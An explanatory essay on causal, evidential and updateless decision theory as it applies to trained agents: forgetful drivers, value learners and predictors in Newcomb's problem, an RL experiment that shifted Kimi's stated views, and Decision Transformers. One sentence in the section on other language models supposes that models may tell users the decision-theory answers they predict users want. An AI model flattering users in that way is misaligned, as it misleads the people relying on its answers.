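A causal driver changes the action at the present junction only and assumes that the other junction follows the existing policy. Continuing at the first junction is then worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. With SIA beliefs, the scores are:

CDT, exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

CDT, continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

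The driver is indifferent, and so has no reason to depart from the best policy. An evidential driver treats the choice of p as evidence about both junctions. With SSA beliefs, splitting each trip's probability between its junctions and adding the parts together again changes nothing, so the score is 4p − 3p², the same as before setting out. The other two combinations lead to slightly worse policies:

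| | SIA beliefs | SSA beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | p = 0.67, worth 1.33 | p = 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| EDT | p = 0.53, worth 1.28 | p = 0.67, worth 1.33 |

So observing the driver's policy would not reveal which theory the driver follows, unless we also knew how the driver forms beliefs about location.

### Taylor's and Oesterheld's results

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) generalises the causal result. Updateless decision theory (UDT) here means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility, as calculated at the start. Taylor's environments resemble POMDPs, except that the agent responds only to its current observation. She proves that a causal agent whose beliefs follow the self-indication assumption (SIA) has no reason to depart from a UDT policy.

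In her proof, she shifts a small amount of probability from one action to another. To find the change in expected utility, she takes the difference between the two actions' values in each state, weights it by how often the agent expects to visit that state, and adds the results. The weights are proportional to the SIA probabilities. For the driver, continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3p at the first junction and loses 3 at the second, which the driver reaches with probability p, so the weighted sum is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. This is also the slope of the driver's expected utility, 4p − 3p², and it is zero at p = 2/3.

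The converse is false. In a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Wei Dai changes the payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for never exiting. The driver should now always continue. But a causal driver whose policy is always to exit is certain to be at the first junction and expects to exit at the second if they continue. Continuing would therefore earn 0 instead of 1, so the driver exits. The worst possible policy, which continues with probability 1/4 and has an expected payoff of 0.875, also passes the causal test, because a driver following it is indifferent between exiting and continuing.

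Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on Taylor's post, showed that the best policy is also consistent with EDT and SSA beliefs. In Wei Dai's example, a driver with these beliefs who follows EDT always continues, because changing p changes the action at both junctions. But when the agent can make several different observations, poor policies can also be consistent with EDT and SSA beliefs. Suppose one copy of a program is in a red room and another is in a blue room. They receive 2 if both press a button, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. In Oesterheld's version of EDT, each copy assumes that the policy for the other room stays fixed, so if the policy is never to press, neither copy has a reason to change it. Oesterheld notes that his result no longer holds if EDT also counts correlations between copies that see different things.

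Demski's correction to his post ranks the three approaches by how well they coordinate an agent's choices, with UDT1.0 standing for an early version of updateless decision theory:

UDT1.0 > EDT+SSA > CDT+SIA

CDT+SIA cannot coordinate copies of an agent even when they see the same thing, and EDT+SSA can coordinate them only when they do. Wei Dai thought UDT1.0 could probably coordinate copies in some cases where they see different things, though other such cases seem to need UDT1.1, a later version that chooses the whole policy at once.

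A policy that merely passes one of these tests may be easier to find than the best policy. According to Tewolde and colleagues, finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is computationally hard, while finding one that passes a causal or evidential test to the same high precision belongs to classes of problems that researchers believe are easier.

### Treating a prediction as another step

Taylor's framework covers Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. The simulation is then another step at which the agent acts, and the agent cannot tell that step from the real choice.

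Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this idea extends. One of their predictors is 75% accurate. It tosses a coin, and on heads fills the opaque box at random. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. The agent always faces the real choice and faces a simulated one half the time, so its SIA probability of being in the simulation is 1/3. If it is in the simulation, taking one box gains the real agent $1 million. Otherwise, taking one box loses $1,000. A causal agent that cares about the real payment therefore favors one box by

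1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Cooper and colleagues extend the method to predictors that do not simulate anybody, provided that the predictors' forecasts vary smoothly with the agent's probabilities for each action. They also show that if a forecast can jump in response to a tiny change in those probabilities, no reasonable theory of such beliefs will always make CDT compatible with the best policy.

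### Scoring policies instead of actions

In a fully observed MDP, a program can score either actions or policies with the same result, because a policy that takes the best action in every state is also the best policy. For a forgetful agent, the choice can make a large difference. Poole and Mackworth's textbook defines a policy's expected utility as a sum over complete histories that fit the policy, so calculating it requires no belief about which junction the driver has reached. But their solving algorithm chooses the last decision first and requires the agent to remember its earlier decisions and observations. If the junctions were treated as separate decisions, the algorithm would produce a plan to continue at the first and exit at the second. That plan is worth 4, but the driver cannot carry it out.

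As in a one-step network, a causal agent that scores policies takes one box or two depending on whether the designer let the policy influence the prediction. In Everitt, Leike and Hutter's model, setting the whole policy leaves the hidden state unchanged, so the causal agent takes both boxes. In Taylor's model, the policy also determines what the simulated copy does, so the best policy is to take one box.

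## What a trained agent has learned

Many programs have no transition table like an MDP planner's and use reinforcement learning instead. They try actions, receive rewards and come to favor the actions that led to high rewards. Nobody writes a decision theory into such a program, so we have to work out its behavior from its learning rule and the environment it was trained in.

### Learning values by trial

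A value-learning agent keeps a number Q(a) for each action in each state, which estimates the reward that follows. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × r

If α is 1/n on the nth trial of an action, Q(a) is the plain average of the rewards so far. A constant α gives recent rewards more weight. In a task with many steps, the agent adds the discounted value of the next state to r, as in the Bellman equation.

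The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q, except that with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. A softmax agent gives every action some probability and favors those with higher Q. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favors them, and designers usually lower the temperature during training.

Q(a) can be read as an estimate of either EDT's score or CDT's. It averages the reward over the rounds in which the agent took a, as an estimate of EDT's score would, but some of those choices were random, and randomised experiments measure the probabilities CDT uses. The two scores are the same in ordinary problems but differ in Newcomb's problem, where Q(a) depends on what the predictor can see.

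### Newcomb's problem, repeated

Suppose the agent plays thousands of rounds, and the prediction matches the action it actually takes 99% of the time, even when it experiments by choosing at random. The average payoffs settle near $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same values EDT assigns, so the agent learns to take one box.

A predictor can do this only if it has some information about the agent's random numbers. In a simulation, the programmer may instead draw the "prediction" after the action. The action then causes the prediction, and a CDT agent that knew this would also take one box, so one-boxing in such a simulation is not evidence against CDT.

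Now suppose that the predictor can read the agent's current policy but not its random numbers. If the policy takes one box with probability q, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability q. Whatever q is, two-boxing pays $1,000 more on average:

| Chance of one-boxing, q | Average after one box | Average after both | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
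| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0% | Never taken | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that shifts its probabilities gradually, and whose estimates keep up with those shifts, will move down this table until it always takes both boxes. At every stage it compares the two actions correctly, but the comparison leaves out the policy's effect on the boxes, because all the rounds being compared come from roughly the same policy.

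The drift could be slow. At q = 90%, the payoffs vary so much that the agent would need about 90,000 rounds of two-boxing to bring the standard error of that average down to $1,000.

The agent ends up choosing as CDT recommends, but this doesn't mean it reasons about causes, because an EDT agent that knew q would get the same two scores. This is the tickle defense, with q in place of the desire to smoke.

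### Scoring actions or policies

Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that an agent that repeats whatever has worked well in similar problems will follow EDT. He calls the proof trivial, and an action's past results do estimate the score EDT gives it.

Three years later, Oesterheld and three co-authors reached a different result for standard learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent which keeps experimenting cannot settle on one-boxing if the predictor responds to its policy. According to the paper, earlier work usually has the learner assign values to the thing it chooses, such as a whole policy. The learners in this paper follow a policy but assign values to single actions.

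An agent that scored whole policies would try "always take one box" for a while and average $1,000,000, then try "always take both" and average $1,000. It would learn to take one box. The two arguments are therefore compatible:

| The predictor responds to | The agent scores | It learns to take |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Actions | One box |
| The policy | Actions | Both boxes, if it settles |
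| The policy | Policies | One box |

Bell and colleagues think a predictor that responds to the policy is more realistic for AI, because software can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code can work out the probabilities it uses. They add that the usual version, with a fixed accuracy for each action, is an ordinary MDP.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that unmodified learners learned to take the action with the highest expected utility in a robot version of Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma. It also concluded that the agent's decision depends most on what the experimenter rewards and how. That fits the table, where the same learning rule produces opposite choices.

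### Cars that other drivers can predict

Bell and colleagues' general model, the Newcomblike decision process, is an MDP in which the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. The other parties do not have to respond rationally, unlike in most of game theory.

The main example is a self-driving car. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers would not know which kind of day it was, and careful driving would probably get better results. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and drivers know they are careful, some people will cut in front of them. Recommendation systems can have a similar problem, because a user may avoid a cat video for fear of being shown only cat videos for weeks.

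To put numbers on the driving case, say that a car can yield or hold its place when another driver tries to merge. Holding its place costs one extra minute per trip, counting the risk of a collision as lost time. Every trip also gets longer as the fleet yields more often, because more drivers cut in:

| Share of merges at which the fleet yields | Trip if this car yields | Trip if it holds its place |
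|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 50% | 35 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 100% | 40 minutes | 41 minutes |

A program that compares single trips will always find that yielding saves a minute, so it will train the whole fleet to yield. Trips will then take 40 minutes, when they would take 31 if every car held its place. The company could discover this difference by running a different policy in each of two similar cities until drivers adapted, then comparing trip times. Randomising solved the hospital's problem with confounders, but randomising from trip to trip would not reveal the difference.

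### Policies that a learner can settle on

The central theorem in the 2021 paper applies to agents that eventually choose the action with the highest Q-value almost all the time, and whose Q-values become accurate for their policy if it settles. If such an agent's policy does settle, every action that the final policy takes must have the highest expected reward available, *given that policy*.

The proof is that if another action were better under the final policy, accurate Q-values would eventually reflect this, and the agent would move away from that policy. The standard methods Q-learning and SARSA meet the accuracy condition when the agent stores its values in a table, tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. The environment must also respond continuously to the policy, so that a tiny change in the agent's action probabilities cannot cause a sudden jump in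 a prediction.

Bell and colleagues call a policy that passes this test strongly ratifiable. The test is close to Jeffrey's ratifiability test, with the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act. Two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing earns far more.

An agent that stops experimenting only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. An agent could therefore settle on taking one box if it stopped trying the alternative early enough.

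A ratifiable policy can be the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, this policy is to play all three moves equally often, and some value learners find it. A game can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays against a copy that samples from the same policy, and they each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, so the agent may get stuck on B.

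### Agents that never settle

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach one. One example is Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper's 1976 paper. Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait in that city. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If Death can predict only the agent's probabilities, the best policy and the only ratifiable one is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy agent always favors one city, so it can never settle on equal probabilities and instead keeps switching which city it favors.

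A softmax agent does better here. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, the cities are worth

Damascus: 10p

Aleppo: 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

These are equal when p is 2/3, which is also the best policy. Over 20,000 runs at each of many settings, the agent reliably found this policy if its temperature fell slowly enough.

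Slow cooling does not always help. In a loss-averse version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. An agent that always played rock would draw every game. But a learner that mostly plays rock discovers that paper beats it, then that scissors beats paper, and so on. Playing all three moves equally often is ratifiable but loses 3 points per game on average. Neither type of agent settled in the runs that Bell and colleagues plotted. They conjecture that a slowly cooling softmax agent never settles in this game, but they prove non-convergence only for a different, specially constructed game.

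Even in Newcomb's problem, the theorem does not guarantee that an agent will end up two-boxing. Suppose an ε-greedy agent values each choice by its average past payoff, currently favors one box, and tries both boxes in 1% of rounds. One-boxing averages $990,000, and two-boxing averages $991,000 when the agent tries it. Once two-boxing moves ahead, the agent switches to it. The predictor sees the new policy, and two-boxing now pays only $11,000 on average. One such round cancels the $1,000 advantages from almost 1,000 earlier trials, so the agent soon returns to one box. It could keep switching for as long as it runs, one-boxing about 99% of the time.

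Taking one box in nearly every round does not show that this agent follows EDT. It does so because its averages still reflect its earlier policy, not its current one.

### Who works out the reward

In these examples, the agent receives the money itself as its reward. In practice, a person or another program often scores the agent's behavior. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) calls this scorer the overseer and asks whose decision theory determines the agent's behavior if the overseer's differs from the agent's.

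If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the reward depends on the outcome, and the agent's own theory decides. If the overseer sees only the action and has to estimate its value, the overseer's theory decides. For a predictor that is 90% accurate, the rewards could be:

| | Reward for one box | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer estimates with P(outcome \| action) | 900,000 | 101,000 |
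| Overseer estimates with P(outcome \| do(action)), box 50% likely to be full | 500,000 | 501,000 |

The action now determines the reward, so CDT and EDT agents both take the action with the higher reward. A value learner would too, even if the predictor responded to its policy.

After the agent has taken both boxes, causal and evidential theorists agree that the opaque box is probably empty, so even an overseer who believes in CDT would honestly estimate the payoff at 101,000. Rewarding the agent by honest estimates would teach it to take one box, so to teach two-boxing, the overseer has to report a figure that she thinks is wrong.

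Oesterheld assumes that the agent already follows one of the two theories and does not settle which one actual learning algorithms follow. The later theorem resolves part of that question, but only for agents that learn values.

### Training a language model against its copy

Developers train language models mostly by directly adjusting the probabilities of responses. An August 2026 LessWrong post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tests one such method on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The experimenters gave the model 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. In one, two market stalls choose whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating.

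Each instance gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses a point and the other gains 2, or 10 in some prompts. None of the prompts contained words such as "cooperate", "prisoner" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the situation.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to a prompt. The experimenters scored each response by its average result against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far it was above or below the group's average. Say that 12 responses cooperate and 4 defect:

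Cooperate: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ 0.47

Defect: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

Group average: 0.75

Training makes defection more likely, whatever the mix of cooperation and defection. But 16 cooperators would score 1 each and 16 defectors would score 0, so the average score falls as training proceeds. One commenter called this "brain damage". Others replied that standard methods do this when they improve a response while treating the copy's behavior as fixed.

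The post points out that this game is equivalent to a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent takes only one box. A commenter extends the argument to Newcomb's problem itself. Let p be the model's probability of taking one box, let x be 1 if a given response takes one box and 0 if it takes both, and let the reward be 10p − x. All the responses in a group come from the same model and so share the same p. Those with x = 0 therefore score higher, and training lowers p.

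A method that compared different *versions* of the model could have the opposite effect. A version with p = 0.9 would average 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 and one with p = 0.1 would average 0.9, so selecting the better version favors one-boxing. Commenters suggest that evolution strategies, which randomly change a model's weights and keep the changes that work, are one such method.

The developer could also reward each instance with the combined points of both. Cooperating takes one point from an instance and gives its copy two, so it would then raise each instance's reward by one point whatever the copy did, and cooperating would be the right choice under both CDT and EDT.

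### What Kimi chose and what it said

Kimi's choices changed as the theory predicts. Before training had much effect, it reasoned on the market-stall prompt that an identical copy would match its choice, so it held its price. By the last of the 70 steps, it still noted that the other vendor was a copy, but argued that slashing its price was better whatever the copy did.

Defecting does not by itself show that a model follows CDT. EDT's advice depends on how unsure the model is about its own probability of cooperating. If it knows that probability exactly, the tickle defense applies and EDT recommends defecting. If it knows only that it always cooperates or always defects, EDT recommends cooperating. Between these extremes, suppose it considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. Cooperating then makes it 2/3 likely that the copy cooperates, and defecting makes it 1/3 likely:

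EDT, cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3

EDT, defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

So this EDT agent defects too.

More surprisingly, Kimi's stated opinions also changed. The experimenters asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT. They also used DTBench, a 2024 benchmark by Oesterheld and others with 130 questions on attitudes to decision theory. Kimi's answers to 24 questions changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 changed in the other direction. Seven of those 24 questions involved a predictor and only three involved a dilemma against a copy, so the change extended beyond the situation in the training prompts.

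The wording of a question still made a large difference:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers CDT to EDT when told that LessWrong users favor one-boxing | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Says that cooperating with a copy is irrational | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Says that LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in this dilemma | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, because LessWrong users typically recommend cooperating. When the question mentioned them, Kimi tended to reason its way to agreeing that cooperation is rational. It seems to have become more likely to make causal arguments, but without adopting one consistent view.

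The experiment compares a single model before and after training, so it cannot separate the effect of rewarding defection from other effects of training on these prompts. A second run that rewarded cooperation on the same prompts would help. The experimenters say their result shows only that such an effect is possible. They designed the setup to produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies train on such direct copies of the dilemma. They have no good estimate of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

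### Other language models

The same post reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) as their favorite in all 100 attempts. Before its extra training, Kimi also tended to prefer FDT or updateless decision theory to EDT when it did not choose CDT. DTBench's attitude questions cannot measure this preference directly, because they score answers only as agreeing with CDT, EDT, both or neither.

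More capable models have so far given answers less favorable to CDT, which may seem odd if reinforcement learning pushes models towards it. One of DTBench's developers takes this as evidence that AI companies do not yet do much of the training that would have this effect. Another commenter doubts that the answers reveal a preference at all. FDT is a niche theory and most people who bring it up like it, so a model may be giving users the answers it predicts they want. Researchers could judge this more easily if they also tested what models do when their choices have consequences.

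A language model's training text includes arguments about Newcomb's problem, and training the model on one kind of task can change its answers on another. A narrow system, such as a pricing program, would also learn to undercut copies of itself if a company trained it against them with the same scoring rule, but it would give no answers about decision theory that the training could change.

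## Models that choose actions by predicting them

Value learners estimate how much reward each action will bring. Other programs learn to predict whole records of observations, actions and results. To act, such a program assumes a good result and picks an action that it predicts would accompany that result.

The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on recorded runs of Atari games and other tasks. At each step it learns to predict the next action from the state, the earlier actions and the return, which is the total reward still to come. To use it, somebody enters a high target return. The model has no value function, yet on these tasks it matched or beat the leading methods for learning from recorded data.

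### The action that goes with a return of 100

Suppose action A pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while action B always pays 50. The records contain 1,000 choices, half of each kind:

| | Received 100 | Received 50 | Received 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| Chose B | 0 | 500 | 0 |

With a target of 100, the model picks A, because everybody who received 100 had chosen A. But A pays only 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, and B pays 50. Only the action and chance affect the payment, so P(outcome | action) equals P(outcome | do(action)), and B is the better choice under both EDT and CDT.

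EDT conditions on the action and averages over the results, whereas this model conditions on the result. The chance of receiving 100 after choosing A is 10%, but the chance that somebody who received 100 had chosen A is 100%. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write the policy for a target return g as

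P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The 450 records in which A returned 0 matter here only because they make a return of 100 rarer. The formula also contains P(a | s), which is how often whoever produced the records chose action a in state s. Neither decision theory would treat that frequency as a reason to act.

A target of 50 would make the model choose B, so its choice depends on the target someone sets. The target also determines the choice in Newcomb's problem. If the records come from players who faced a 99% accurate predictor, only two-boxers received $1,001,000, so a model with that target takes both boxes. With a target of $1,000,000, it takes only one box. Neither choice is evidence that the model follows CDT or EDT.

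### Control as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews a more mathematical predecessor of the Decision Transformer. This method adds a yes-or-no variable, "optimal", to every step of an MDP. It shifts the rewards so that none is positive, then sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward). Finally, the method computes the probability of each action given that every remaining step is optimal.

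If actions have certain results, the probability of a run is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the best run is also the most likely. If chance plays a part, the score of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′))

The exponential gives a rare but excellent result far too much weight. In the example, A scores log(0.1 × e¹⁰⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 97.7 and B scores 50. The ranking also depends on the units. If we count the payments in hundreds, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.5, which reverses the order. Changing the units would not change how CDT or EDT ranks the actions.

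Levine attributes the problem to conditioning on success, which changes the probabilities of events outside the agent's control. Among successful runs, A nearly always pays, so the program plans as if it could influence whether A pays. His correction keeps the transition probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy change. The score is then r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), as in the Bellman equation. This gives 10 for A and 50 for B. The corrected method still gives every action some probability, but it weighs outcomes as CDT does. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) proposes a further modification, K-learning, for agents that also have to learn how the system works.

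### How much luck a model can tolerate

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a return-conditioned model can fall short of its target. Let ε be the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result, α the smallest share of records that reach the target from any starting state, and H the number of steps. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the target falls by each reward received, the average shortfall is at most

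ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a deterministic environment ε is zero, so a model with the right target does as well as possible, provided that some records reach that target. For A and B, with payments rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The limit on the shortfall is then 2.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1.

Choosing a better target does not always help. In one of their examples, a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 1 − ε and a bad one gives a return of 1 with probability ε, but the records contain the good action only a fraction ε of the time. The only other return is 0, so 1 is the best target available. If ε is 1%, successes with the good action make up 0.99% of all records, and so do successes with the bad action. A model with a target of 1 therefore picks the good action half the time and succeeds in 50% of cases, when it could succeed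 in 99%.

None of the environments in their experiments had random dynamics, so the experiments tested a different weakness: a return-conditioned model may never combine the good first half of one record with the good second half of another, as a value learner can. Value-based methods did better on most of the benchmark datasets, but the Decision Transformer outperformed them on a set of 25 human demonstrations of a hand manipulating a pen.

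*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tests the problem of luck with a gambling task. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. In records of random choices, a third of the choices that paid 1 were this gamble. A model trained on these records and given a target of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time, and averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 ≈ −0.17. Training on more records of random choices does not change this.

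They also used Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes failed to play in the rightmost column, and a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. The best possible average is 1 in each task:

| | Decision Transformer | CQL, a value-based method | ESPER, their repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

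The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, the model never averaged more than 0.2. The results on the other two tasks support the theory more clearly. In 2048, the Decision Transformer performed the same with all 5 million recorded steps as with 5% of them.

ESPER sorts the records into groups so that knowing a record's group does not help predict what the environment will do next. It then replaces each record's return with its group's average. In the example, the groups would be the people who chose A, with an average of 10, and the people who chose B, with an average of 50. A model with a target of 50 then chooses B. This restores the expected values that the original method left out. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and with how the records happen to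 fall into groups.

Luck can also come from a weak opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes an earlier fix that sets the target to the return against the strongest possible opponent, but this return is accurate only if the game is deterministic.

### Later versions

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these limits as fundamental to the Decision Transformer. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that a simpler method, which discards the records with low returns and imitates the rest, did as well or better on robot tasks with sparse rewards. This method does not correct for luck, though, since the best 5% of the records in the example all contain A.

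*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) is more favorable to such methods. It proves that imitating successful records is a cautious way of improving on the old policy, and that it cannot make results worse if "success" faithfully represents the real objective. One faithful definition is to label each record a success with probability proportional to its return. All 50 of the lucky A records then count as successes, along with about 250 of the 500 B records. The model picks B with probability 250/300, or 83%, and its average payment rises from 30 to 43. Repeating the process with records from the new policy raises the probability of B to 96%.

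Progress is slow when the actions are similar. If two arms of a slot machine succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Setting a high threshold for success can speed this up, but setting it too high can make the average result worse. Russo gives an example with 100 arms, where 99 have highly variable payoffs that average 0.5, and one reliably returns about 0.9. A moderately high threshold favors the reliable arm, but a very high one favors the variable arms.

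Developers of language models use the same idea when they train a model on its own correct answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that training on human preferences can also be read as conditioning on preferred outcomes. Luck matters less when a model only writes text, because the result of adding a word is certain, but it matters again if success depends on a user's reply or a web search.

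In robotics, newer systems condition on whether an action was better than usual. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains a value function to predict how a task will go, uses it to estimate each action's advantage over the robot's usual behavior, and labels the action good or bad. The robot then acts with the label set to "good". On some of the hardest tasks, the full training method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The method also used human corrections, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the labels.

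In the example, the average payment is 30, so A's advantage is −20 and B's is +20, and the robot would choose B. However, the value function scores situations, not actions, so the advantage has to be estimated from what happened in the few steps after the action. A bad action could still get a good label if it was followed by good luck. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a model to predict these labels directly.

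### Taking one's own action as evidence

Russo's guarantee assumes that whoever produced the records chose on the basis of the same state the model sees. An expert may have known more. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show the choice and the result, but not what the expert knew:

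```
Location ----> Choice
    |             |
    v             |
 Result <---------+
```

A model trained on these records has no reason to prefer either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. In the records, everybody who opened box 1 found the prize, so P(prize | box 1) is 1. The model now predicts the prize with certainty, although its random pick had nothing to do with the location. Cutting the arrow into Choice gives the correct probability:

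P(prize | do(box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The mistake does more damage when the model chooses repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. If the model mistakes its own pull for the expert's, the pull alone makes that arm six times as likely to be the best, relative to any other arm. A win multiplies these odds by 3 and a loss divides them by 3:

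| | Own pull counted as the expert's | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Odds × 18 | Odds × 3 |
| Loss | Odds × 2 | Odds ÷ 3 |

So even a losing pull makes the model more confident in the arm. In one run, the model pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. Two of the three runs of this kind settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs that treated pulls as interventions were mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

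*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from language models. A model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper may generate "Maxwell" as a guess. The guess then becomes part of the model's input, and the model may continue the text as if a knowledgeable writer had supplied the name.

### The data needed for a repair

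Ortega and colleagues' fix treats the model's past actions as interventions and everything it observes as ordinary evidence. In the slot machine example, this leaves out the factor of 6. The designer has to know the causal structure to apply the fix, because if opening a box determined where the prize was, the model's certainty about the prize's location after choosing would be correct.

A model can learn to make this distinction if an expert who knows the hidden facts is available during training. The model acts, and the expert says what they would have done in the same situation. Training rewards the model for giving the expert's action a high probability, but the run continues from the model's own action.

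Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general. Once the model acts differently from the expert in a record, that record can't show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with the model's action may come from a case with different hidden facts. More records of the same kind do not solve this. The problem disappears if the model's observations reveal what the expert knew, and it may be small if they reveal most of it.

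To repair this without an expert, Douglas and colleagues propose letting the model act, recording the results and retraining it on them. In the box example, half of its random picks would find the frog, so the new records would give P(prize | box 1) as 50%. The results have to come from the environment. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a language model only on its own text will reinforce its earlier mistakes.

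Retraining also helps with a related fault. In a game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, sequences that start with a heart win half the time, and all others lose. Among random players, 1/8 win with diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with a heart. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would play the remaining diamonds correctly. It treats its first card as evidence that a random player will choose the next two. If we retrain it on its own winning games, the chance of starting with a diamond rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such retraining approaches the best policy, and they report improvements in small games with Decision Transformers.

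### Which mistakes are evidential

EDT would not choose A for its rare payment of 100, because it would average over all of A's results. The mistake with the boxes is closer to EDT, because the model uses P(result | action) where CDT uses P(result | do(action)). But an agent that knows it picked a box at random has no reason to treat the pick as a sign of where the prize is, so EDT also gives a probability of 50%. The 100% figure describes the expert's choices, just as the 57% chance of rain described people who had seen a forecast. EDT would give 100% only on Shpitser's narrow reading, which allows it to use only the recorded distribution.

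CDT and EDT disagree when the model's own choice is actually connected with the hidden facts. Suppose a predictor forecasts the model's choice in Newcomb's problem with 99% accuracy. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, it will take both boxes. If we instead retrain it repeatedly on its own games, with Russo's faithful labels, it will learn to take one box, as a value learner would against the same predictor. Both repairs correct the mistake with the prize and the frog, but in Newcomb's problem the first follows CDT and the second follows EDT.

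## Checking a narrow system in use

A company that runs a routing or pricing program may have bought it from somebody else, without learning how the developers trained it. It can still find out whether the difference between causal and evidential decision theory affects the program's choices by asking five questions in order:

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
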